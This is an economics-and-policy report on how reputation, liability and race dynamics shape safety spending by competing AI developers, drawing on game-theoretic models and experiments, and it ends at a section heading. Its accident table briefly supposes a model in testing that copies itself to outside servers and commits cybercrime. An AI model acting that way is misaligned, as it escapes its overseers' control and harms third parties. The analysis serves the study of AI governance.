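# Reputation and liability as incentives for safety among competing AI developers

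## What problem are reputation and liability meant to solve?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI systems, which write software, answer medical questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. These systems earn money for their developers, but they can also do damage, much of which can fall on people who aren't the company's customers. A model might help a thief break into a stranger's bank account. A developer can reduce the risk by testing a model for longer, restricting who may use it or delaying its release. All of these precautions cost money, and most also give competitors time to catch up or get ahead.

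Governments can respond by requiring official approval before a company releases a model. Two older tools, reputation and liability, work without such approval. Reputation matters because customers, investors, employees and governments may turn away from a company that behaves recklessly. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Economists have studied both since the 1970s, mostly with cars, drugs and pollution in mind, and have only recently turned to AI.

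### Why a developer spends too little

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, sets out the basic calculation. A company's care level, x, is the amount it spends on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident does harm worth H, the total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the precautions plus the expected harm. At the care level that minimizes this total, the last dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm bears the same total cost, so it chooses the same care level.

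Suppose instead that the company bears a tenth of the harm. It now minimises x + 0.1p(x)H, and it stops spending once another dollar would prevent less than ten dollars of expected harm. It won't build a safeguard that costs $1m and spares strangers $5m of expected harm. This can happen even if nobody at the company is malicious or mistaken about the risk.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of researchers, lists externalities among the market failures of general-purpose AI. Its example is systems that produce fake intimate images of real people, who suffer the psychological and social harm. According to the report, companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

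Competition gives AI developers a reason to do less safety testing. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked what happens when the largest reward goes to whichever company arrives first. A company that cuts back on testing improves its expected position in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others can recover by cutting back too. Once they all have, their relative positions are about the same as before, but every system is more dangerous. Each company is tempted by the race advantage, which is whatever a developer gains over its rivals by moving faster, such as customers, capital or a lasting lead.

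The argument holds only if being first is worth a good deal, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Investors, at least, have bet heavily on size and speed. In March 2025 they valued OpenAI at $300bn, on revenue of $3.7bn the year before. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Any of them could have slowed down alone, but they kept up the pace. Their behaviour fits the account of a race that nobody can leave without losing a lot, although it is easy to express support for a slowdown.

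Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

### Reputation, liability and rules before release

In a reputation market, buyers, investors, staff or governments reward or punish a developer for its conduct. To do so, they must learn of the conduct and have something they can withhold from the developer. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four practices that can help: insurers price a company's risk, auditors examine it, large buyers include safety in their purchasing standards, and investors make checks before they commit money. The weak point is that buyers often lack information about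 safety. Consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and a large AI model is no easier to inspect.

Liability comes in several legal forms. Under negligence, a developer pays only if the injured party shows that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product. In the United States, it combines strict and negligence-like standards in a mix that varies by state.

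*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. The owners of the damaged machines would have to trace the damage to the company under either negligence or strict liability, but only negligence would also require them to show that the company's containment fell short of reasonable care.

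Legislatures can also set rules that apply before release, such as safety standards that developers must meet or a licence requirement for training or deploying certain models. These rules bind a company whether or not anyone has been harmed, and they don't rely on a victim who can identify who was responsible and afford a lawyer. However, the regulator has to know what to require.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. His formal model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both together is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge,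 while injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

AI developers know more about their models than regulators or plaintiffs do. They know which problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. This secrecy makes it harder for regulators to write good rules and for plaintiffs to prove what went wrong, so it is not enough reason to prefer liability to regulation.

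Recent American policy has relied on voluntary promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks damage to its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit if someone gets hurt.

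### Which harms each tool can reach

How well reputation and liability work depends on who gets hurt and how often. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) classifies accidents by these two factors. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a stake in the policy conclusions, but the classification draws on standard accident economics.

| | Harm to customers | Third-party harm |
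|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
| **Rare, sudden and above $100m** | A coding agent plants a bug in a client's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes |

*Trout's accident matrix, with the AI examples from the article.*

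Third-party harm is harm to people who are neither the developer's customers nor in any contract with it. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an example. The same fault can harm both customers and third parties. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake defect, which could have endangered pedestrians as well as drivers.

In Shavell's model, buyers who can see how risky each company's product is add the expected loss to the price and choose the product with the lowest total. Companies then take the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers know only the industry's average risk, a company that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it, so without liability it spends nothing on safety.

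Business customers may be better placed to press AI providers for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a provider's AI and bear the cost when it misbehaves. Those costs affect the provider's profit, so it invests in safety even though it faces no lawsuits or direct loss of reputation. This incentive doesn't cover harm to third parties that costs these companies nothing.

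Third parties can only sue, because they aren't customers and have no business to withdraw, and the developer's customers may be content. Pollution is the closest comparison with a long record. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies lost significant market value after breaking environmental laws, but that the losses were about the size of the legal penalties. Investors seem to have priced in the fines and damages but little loss of trust. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

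An average over many violations is a poor guide to the effects of a single disaster. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators were angry at the whole American nuclear industry. Its companies shared a collective reputation, which is the trust or distrust people have in an entire industry. A developer can therefore still lose business after a catastrophe that harms people who aren't its customers, but its careful competitors bear part of the loss.

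Companies also have more incentive to fix frequent problems. Chatbots often state falsehoods confidently, and users notice. A company that fixed this would win customers from its competitors, so competition gives developers a reason to fund the research. A precaution against something that may never happen brings in no comparable sales, so a company competing for next year's revenue will find it easy to postpone.

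Trout cites in support a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, or much more. When the examples of safety research included everyday problems like biased decisions, that total stayed the same but fewer experts chose "much more". This suggests that they worry most about neglect of rare disasters. However, the survey measured experts' opinions rather than companies' spending.

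The hardest accidents to prevent are rare ones that harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers have little reason to act beforehand, and the developer has no series of small accidents to learn from. The incentive to prevent these accidents therefore has to come mostly from liability.

### The compliance condition

A simple test brings the two tools together. A developer is considering whether to cut a corner, say by skipping a month of safety testing. Cutting it does not pay when

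**qR + ΔphD > s + g**

The left side is what the developer can expect to lose, and the right side is what it gains. The figures in the last column are fictional and serve as a base case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| s | Money saved by cutting the corner | $50m |
| g | Race advantage gained | $150m |
| q | Chance that the conduct becomes known | 0.2 |
| R | Loss from damaged reputation if it does | $400m |
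| Δp | Added chance of an accident | 1% |
| h | Chance that the developer has to pay, if the accident happens | 0.5 |
| D | Sum it then pays | $10bn |

The accident in this example would do $30bn of harm, but D is only $10bn because that is the most the company could pay before it ran out of money.

The expected loss of reputation is 0.2 × $400m, or $80m, and the expected liability is 0.01 × 0.5 × $10bn, or $50m, for a total of $130m. Cutting the corner saves the company $50m and gives it a race advantage worth $150m, a gain of $200m. The company therefore cuts the corner, and the expected penalties would have to grow by more than $70m to deter it.

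This choice is bad for everyone else. A 1% added chance of $30bn in harm is an expected loss of $300m, six times what the company saves on testing. The advantage gained in the race offsets little of that loss, since much of it is business that a rival would otherwise have had. Without the race, the same penalties would have been enough to deter the company, because $130m exceeds the $50m saved on testing.

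The legal and practical differences described earlier all change the values of these symbols. Audits and leaks raise q. R is higher when customers can easily switch, and tends to be lower when only strangers are harmed. A move from negligence to strict liability raises h, because victims no longer have to prove negligence.

The test leaves out a good deal. It assumes the developer cares only about money, which Askell and colleagues regard as a useful worst case, not a description of the people who run AI companies. It ignores delay, although the developer saves money at once and a court judgment may take years. It also treats the two penalties as separate, although in practice the public would often learn of the skipped tests through an accident. Finally, no developer knows Δp precisely, and one that sincerely believes the added risk is 0.1 per cent will count $5m of expected liability instead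 of the $50m in the base case.

Later sections change one number at a time.

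## How does a race change what a developer spends on safety?

The race advantage in the compliance condition is a fixed $150m. In practice, a company that skips a month of testing pulls ahead only if its rivals keep testing. Game theory is the study of choices like this, where each party's result depends on what the others choose.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, face the base case at the same time. Each can finish its safety tests or cut them short. If both finish, neither gains or loses anything. If only A cuts its tests short, it saves $50m, takes $150m of business from B and expects to lose $130m through reputation and liability, which leaves A $70m better off and B $150m worse off. If both cut their tests short, neither takes business from the other. Each saves $50m and expects to lose $130m, which leaves it $80m worse off.

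| | B is safe | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 0, 0 | −150, 70 |
| **A cuts** | 70, −150 | −80, −80 |

*Payoffs in $m, with A's first.*

If B stays safe, A gains $70m by cutting and nothing by staying safe. If B cuts, A loses $80m by cutting too and $150m by staying safe. Cutting is $70m better in both cases, and B faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut although both would have been better off if they had finished their tests.

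A larger expected penalty can remove the incentive to cut safety spending. Whatever B does, cutting saves A $50m and is worth another $150m in the race, because A either takes business from B or keeps business it would otherwise lose. Staying safe is therefore the better choice for A once the expected penalty exceeds $200m. In the base case, this happens when the chance that the conduct becomes known rises from 0.2 to above 0.375.

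If the race advantage rises to $600m, a company that is alone in cutting safety spending gains $520m, and the penalty needed to stop it rises to $650m, five times the penalty in the base case. Better detection can't raise the penalty that far. Even if the conduct were certain to come out and the developer certain to pay after an accident, it would expect to lose only $400m in reputation and $100m in liability. Customers would have to react more strongly, or the company would have to be able to pay for more of the $30bn of harm. If it could pay for all of it, its total expected loss would reach $700m, more than the $650m needed.

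The penalty in this game is also the same whether or not the rival misbehaves, which may be wrong for reputation. Customers who are angry with A have nowhere safer to go if B has cut its testing too. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.5, and a company loses $400m of reputation if it cuts testing alone but only $200m if both do. A company that cuts alone expects to lose $250m, so cutting alone doesn't pay. But if both are already cutting, each expects to lose only $150m, and neither gains by returning to full testing. The companies can therefore settle into both testing fully or both cutting, depending on what each expects the other to do.

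### More rivals and more information

Later models of AI races often build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which any number of teams each choose how much safety to give up.

1. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
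3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, finishes first.
4. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

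Start with teams that don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, because a rival's success costs the team e and happens only if the rival's system works. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

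**safety level = μ / (e × n)**

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. A team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it gives up less by gambling.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example, as the formulas for the other two cases show.

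| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

*Risk of disaster with μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and it drops nearly all of them if the second team is close behind. But extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut safety.

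Armstrong and colleagues' model includes no courts or customers, but it is easy to add a penalty F that the winner pays if its system causes a disaster. With e = 1 and no information, the same balancing of gain and loss gives a safety level of F/(1 + F) + μ/n. In the race with five teams, a penalty worth half as much as a successful system would raise the safety level from 0.4 to 0.73 and cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 27%. A penalty can therefore greatly reduce the risk even in a crowded race, provided the company is still solvent and the courts still work after the disaster.

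### When is it worth rushing?

Teams in that model make one choice and cannot change it. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) split the race into many rounds and asked which habits spread when developers copy whoever is doing well.

In each round, a SAFE developer pays for precautions and moves one step, while an UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves v steps (s in the paper), where v is greater than 1. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Each round brings a little income, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

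One example is a race of 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, with v = 1.5 and p = 0.6, ignoring the small sums earned and spent along the way. Payoffs are averaged per round, so a developer that finishes early gets a higher payoff.

- Two SAFE developers share the prize after 100 rounds, which is worth 50 a round to each.
- An UNSAFE developer racing a SAFE one finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. That is worth 150 a round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so it expects 60. The SAFE developer gets nothing.
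- Two UNSAFE developers share the prize after 67 rounds. Each would get 75 a round but, after the risk of a setback, expects 30.

A developer again does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 60 rather than 50 if the rival is SAFE, and 30 rather than nothing if the rival also cuts corners. But both would again do better if both were SAFE, since each would get 50 rather than 30.

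How high must the risk be before this changes? Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for short races with a large prize. Developers as a group do better if all are SAFE when

**p > 1 − 1/v**

which is 0.33 in this example. But SAFE habits spread through the population only when

**p > 1 − 1/(3v)**

which is 0.78. The second formula comes from adding up what each type earns against both types of opponent. A SAFE developer earns 50 + 0, and an UNSAFE one earns (1 − p) × (150 + 75). The first sum is larger only if p exceeds 0.78.

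The dilemma occurs between the two thresholds, where the race makes developers careless even though everyone would prefer a careful industry. Above the upper threshold of 0.78, the danger to the developers themselves is enough to keep them careful. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94 because one careless team can take the prize from four careful ones.

Below 0.33, developers do best if they all rush. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn against regulating it. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race. They also tried a version in which a setback hurts the rival too, but it still excludes outsiders, and both thresholds for short races stayed the same. If the setback were a cyberattack on strangers, a rush that benefited every developer could easily be bad for society, so the lower threshold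 is too high when third parties could be harmed.

In Han and colleagues' model, outsiders can also discover unsafe conduct, in which case the developer loses its income for that round. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because a developer that loses its income in every later round still wins the prize, which it values more than that income.

In a long race, by contrast, the income from each round matters more than a distant prize. Suppose each round is worth 4 to the market as a whole and precautions cost 1. If nobody ever discovers unsafe conduct, always being SAFE beats never being SAFE only when the risk of a setback is above 64%. If outsiders discover it half the time, always being SAFE is better even with no risk of a setback. Lost sales can therefore deter unsafe conduct by a developer that expects to compete for customers for decades, but they have little effect on one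 that thinks a decisive lead is two years away.

### Punishing the careless and rewarding the careful

A follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models developers that can respond to each other's conduct. A punisher is careful itself and slows down any rival that was careless in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the media or refusing to share research. A rewarder helps careful rivals move faster, perhaps by lending them staff. Both give up some of their own speed to do this.

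Suppose that a punisher loses exactly as much speed as it takes from its rival. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both, punishers can displace careless developers throughout the dilemma zone. A weaker punishment works only in the upper part of the zone, where the risk satisfies

**p > 1 − 1/(v + 2W/r)**

Here W is the number of steps in the race and r is the number of rounds that the slowed developer needs to finish. In the example with v = 1.5 and p = 0.6, r has to be at least 200. The punisher would have to cut both speeds by one step per round, so the careless developer would slow from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the punisher would stop.

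No company is likely to stop its own work to slow a competitor by two-thirds. In the simulations, punishment works much better when it slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little. That is a reason to leave punishment to customers and courts, who can punish a careless developer without slowing its careful rival.

Punishment that harms its target a lot and the punisher little drives out fast development even where the risk is low and developers as a group would do better by moving fast. Rewards do not have this effect. Other careful developers accept rewarders' help without giving any in return, so the rewarders die out and, where the risk is low, fast developers take over again. In the dilemma zone, though, punishment works at least as well as rewards, unless the rewards are large and add far more to the recipient's speed than the giver loses. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards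 are the safer choice when a technology's danger is unknown, and that punishment suits technologies already known to be dangerous.

The punishment in this model is the same for a harmless shortcut and a reckless one. Liability varies more with the risk, since a shortcut that hardly raises the chance of an accident hardly raises the damages a developer can expect to pay. Reputational harm varies with the risk only if the public can tell harmless shortcuts from reckless ones, and a headline about skipped tests may not explain how much the tests mattered.

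### How much does the size of the prize matter?

These race models end with one winner or a tie, but the industry of 2026 seems less clear-cut. Five of the companies that signed the White House accord develop leading AI models, and customers can switch between them. Askell and colleagues also point out that AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small.

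*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. Three companies divide their computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A company that is a year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any of the companies destroys the business of all three.

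Each company speeds up until another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by exactly

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects impatience for profits. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies and Gan's other figures, the sum is 0.083. The whole race carries a hazard of 1.39, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the companies jointly chose a single pace to maximize their combined profits, they would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.0025.

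| Prize as a share of the total value | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

*Effect of the prize in Gan's model with three companies.*

The direction of these results is more reliable than the figures. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the research share in the middle row. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10%. Adding companies raises the risk, as a larger prize does. The risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that each company's share of the total hazard shrinks as others join. When Gan instead gave every company a fixed hazard of its own, some slowed down as rivals joined, but the total risk still rose.

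In Gan's model, each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. If each had to count all of it, roughly as if it were liable for its rivals' losses, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. If the companies kept ignoring their rivals' losses but speed no longer helped to win the prize, the chance would fall to 12%. So when the danger is this high, removing the advantage of speed helps more than making companies compensate their rivals. But when Gan started from a 25% risk, the companies' disregard for harm to rivals explained more than half of the excess danger on average. Neither calculation includes losses to the public, which liability would also have to cover.

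When Gan required all three companies to raise the share of computing power they used for safety from 5% to 25%, they put everything else into capability research, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common pace set for all three, the risk would have been 4%. In Gan's view, the White House accord has this weakness because it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. If one company slowed almost to a stop on its own, the other two would slow only partly and the risk would still be 57%.

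*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that if a catastrophe would hurt every racer equally, whoever caused it, the danger doesn't affect any racer's decision about whether to move first. A company that holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway and also loses the prize. This conclusion is too strong if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely, as it does in Gan's model. But the argument still shows why shared danger is a poor substitute for liability, which falls only on the company responsible.

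### When will rivals hold back together?

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety:

- each is more confident that the others will cooperate;
- there is more to gain if all of them cooperate;
- a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't;
- a company gains less by cutting corners while the others cooperate;
- all of them lose more if nobody cooperates.

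The last four conditions in the table at the start of this section correspond to the payoffs of 0, −150, 70 and −80. Reputation and liability work mainly by lowering the payoffs for cutting safety, 70 and −80. A company's confidence that its rival will stay safe makes no difference in that game, because cutting is $70m better whatever the rival does. In the version where shared misconduct does less damage to reputation, a company should stay safe if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

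Repeated interaction also helps, since a company that skimps on safety can expect its rivals to respond later. But Askell and colleagues warn that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would make the race more like a one-time interaction, and customers and courts might then react too late.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two companies profit from advancing their technology, but each advance risks a disaster that would put both out of business. Each company can stop at any time, but once it stops it cannot restart.

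If both companies can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has less to gain from a larger lead than to lose in a disaster. If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may never stop, which makes disaster certain. The same can happen even when they learn reasonably quickly, if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

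Faster monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate. A company that will soon learn of its rival's decision may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, both keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that even faster monitoring removes the incentive to wait, so a small improvement in transparency could be worse than none, even though a large one helps.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals raised the risk. The difference is that the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. If a company publishes its capabilities but gives nobody a way to check whether it has slowed down, it may only show its rivals how fast they need to move to compete.

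AI companies reveal at most part of their work. They use new models internally before releasing them, and the White House accord doesn't require them to publish the results of its audits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that a longer delay between building a capability and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In that model, profit-seeking companies race when the danger to their own profits is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either. They would hold back over a wider range of dangers if they also had to count society's losses.

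People don't necessarily behave like the players in these models. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played technology companies online, in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often winners had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

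Participants' caution did not differ significantly between a maximum of 60% and one of 90%, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90%. Many participants chose Unsafe even at 90%. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among participants who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Participants also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on either pattern. The participants also bore all the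 risk themselves, whereas much of the risk an AI company takes can fall on other people.

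## When is a good safety reputation worth keeping?

In the compliance condition, R is the future profit a company loses when its reputation is damaged, set at $400m. A trusted company can charge more or sell more than a distrusted one, and it loses the extra profit once people learn that it skimped on safety. R therefore depends on how much extra profit trust brings each year and how long the company expects that profit to continue.

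*Seller Reputation*, a survey of the economics by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), distinguishes reputations that reflect a fixed trait from those that reflect a choice. A chef's reputation may reflect talent, which buyers discover by eating the food. It may also reflect whether the chef pays for fresh ingredients, and buyers then have to judge whether the chef benefits from being honest. Skipping a safety test is a choice, so this section mostly uses models in which a seller behaves well only as long as doing so is profitable.

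### Why trust has to be profitable

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts to enforce promises. Buyers can't check a product's quality before they buy, but they tell each other everything they learn afterwards, so a seller that cheats one buyer loses all of them for good.

Under perfect competition, the threat of losing customers is not enough to keep sellers honest. The price of a good product just covers the cost of making it, so an honest seller has no extra profit to lose if its customers leave. It earns more by selling one batch of bad products at the full price. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for any quality they can't check in advance. Good products therefore reach the market only if they sell for more than they cost to make, because the prospect of losing that profit gives sellers a reason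 to stay honest.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how far a product's price must exceed its cost for the seller to maintain its quality. Suppose that a safe product costs $100 to make, the worst legal version costs $60, and the interest rate is 10%. Buyers purchase one a year and discover the quality only by using it. A seller that cheats saves $40 once but gives up its future profit. At a price of $104, an honest seller earns $4 a year, and $4 every year from next year onwards is worth $40 today. The seller therefore stays honest at $104 or more and cheats at any lower price.

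The $4 is a return on money the seller has already given up. A new company has no reputation, so in Shapiro's model it has to sell its first safe product at the $60 price and lose $40. Klein and Leffler add that established companies compete away the apparent profit by spending on things that are worthless without customers, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. A company that cheats loses this investment, which gives it a reason not to cheat.

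Legal minimum standards reduce the margin needed to sustain a good reputation. If the worst legal version cost $80 to make instead of $60, a company that cheated would save only $20, and a margin of $2 would be enough. Companies with good reputations would lose because their reputations would be worth less. Buyers who preferred the cheapest version would also lose.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Let π be the yearly profit it owes to being trusted, G the one-time gain from cutting a corner, and q the chance that people find out. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year, about 0.91 at 10% interest. Discovery costs the company π every year from next year on, which is worth πδ/(1 − δ) today. This is R. Reputation alone keeps the company honest when qR is at least as large as G, or

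**δ ≥ G / (G + qπ)**

At 10% interest, the base case's R of $400m corresponds to a π of $40m a year. If q is 0.2 and a company would gain only the $50m saving, δ has to be at least 0.86, so a company that discounts the future at 10% a year stays honest. The race advantage raises G to $200m and the required δ to 0.96. Only a company that discounts the future at 4% a year or less would then stay honest for the sake of its reputation.

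### Slow discovery, short races and large prizes

Shapiro shows that the honest seller's margin has to be higher when buyers purchase rarely, are slow to notice bad quality or to change their minds, or find quality hard to see even after purchase. He gives safety features as an example of the last case. If buyers in the $100 example took five years to notice that a product was unsafe, a dishonest seller could save $40 five times before losing them, and the margin needed to prevent this would rise from $4 to about $24. If buyers had a one-in-five chance of noticing each year, the margin would have to be $20.

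This is a serious problem for safeguards against rare disasters, because a developer could drop one and operate for a decade without an accident. Customers would have to pay a lot extra to make keeping the safeguard worthwhile for the developer, and during those years they couldn't tell whether it was still in place.

Even when buyers are certain to discover a product's quality, they do so only after buying it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that this delay alone makes reputation an imperfect incentive. Sellers who must choose their quality once and for all choose a lower quality than they would if buyers could see it before buying.

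A known end to trading can remove the incentive to protect a reputation. Klein and Leffler suppose that everyone knows the date of a company's last sale. The company will cheat on that sale, since it has no later customers to lose. Buyers expect this and will pay only for the lowest quality, so the company has nothing to gain by being honest in the sale before, and it will cheat on that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale, however high the profit margin. If buyers know only that the company will close some day, reputation can still work, although a few of them will be cheated.

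AI companies don't know when their race will end, but they may expect it to end soon. Suppose that every year there is a 20% chance that one company takes a decisive lead, after which the trust of today's customers no longer earns any company money. R then falls from $400m to about $107m. If the chance is 50% a year, R falls to $33m, and with q at 0.2 the expected loss is less than $7m. Han and colleagues found the same effect in their short races, where the prize mattered more than the income earned during the race.

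The gain from cutting corners on safety can be large enough to outweigh reputation, even in a long race. If a company could gain $2bn this way, then at 10% interest and with q at 0.2, its reputation for safety would have to bring in $1bn of profit a year to deter it. That is possible for a company with tens of billions in revenue, but customers may be staying for other reasons, such as the quality of the model's code.

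### Selling a good name

A founder who plans to retire next year can sell the company, and a buyer will pay more for one that customers trust. Ruining its reputation would therefore cost the founder money, even though the lost sales would have come after the founder retired. The founder's position differs from that of Klein and Leffler's company on its last sale, which has no future sales to lose.

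Steven Tadelis, an economist, has studied the sale of business names in several models. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, sellers work for only two periods and can keep their name, invent a new one or buy another seller's. The track record belongs to the name, which can outlast its owners. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an owner who plans to sell has a reason to care about the last job.

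Trade in names has a drawback for customers. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, assumed that customers can't see when a name changes hands, and found that good names never end up only with good sellers. If only good sellers bought them, a good name would prove quality, and bad sellers would then pay a lot for one too.

Customers may not mind a change of owner even when they see it. In the model of Hakenes and Peitz (2004), they believe the new owner is as good as the old one, and in equilibrium they are right, so a reputation keeps its price. Filipovich (2000) is more sceptical about the trade in names. He asked whether sellers cheat less near the end of their careers if they can sell their names, and found that in several model economies the trade didn't improve what buyers got and could make it worse.

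Shareholders in AI companies who expect a short career or an early exit can still have a reason to protect a company's safety reputation, because they can sell their shares long before the race ends and a good reputation can raise the price. But the price reflects only what investors know, so an owner who sells before anyone discovers a skipped test gets the full price. The incentive is also weaker if investors expect the race to end soon, because they will then pay for only a few years of benefit from the reputation.

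### When the rival is no safer

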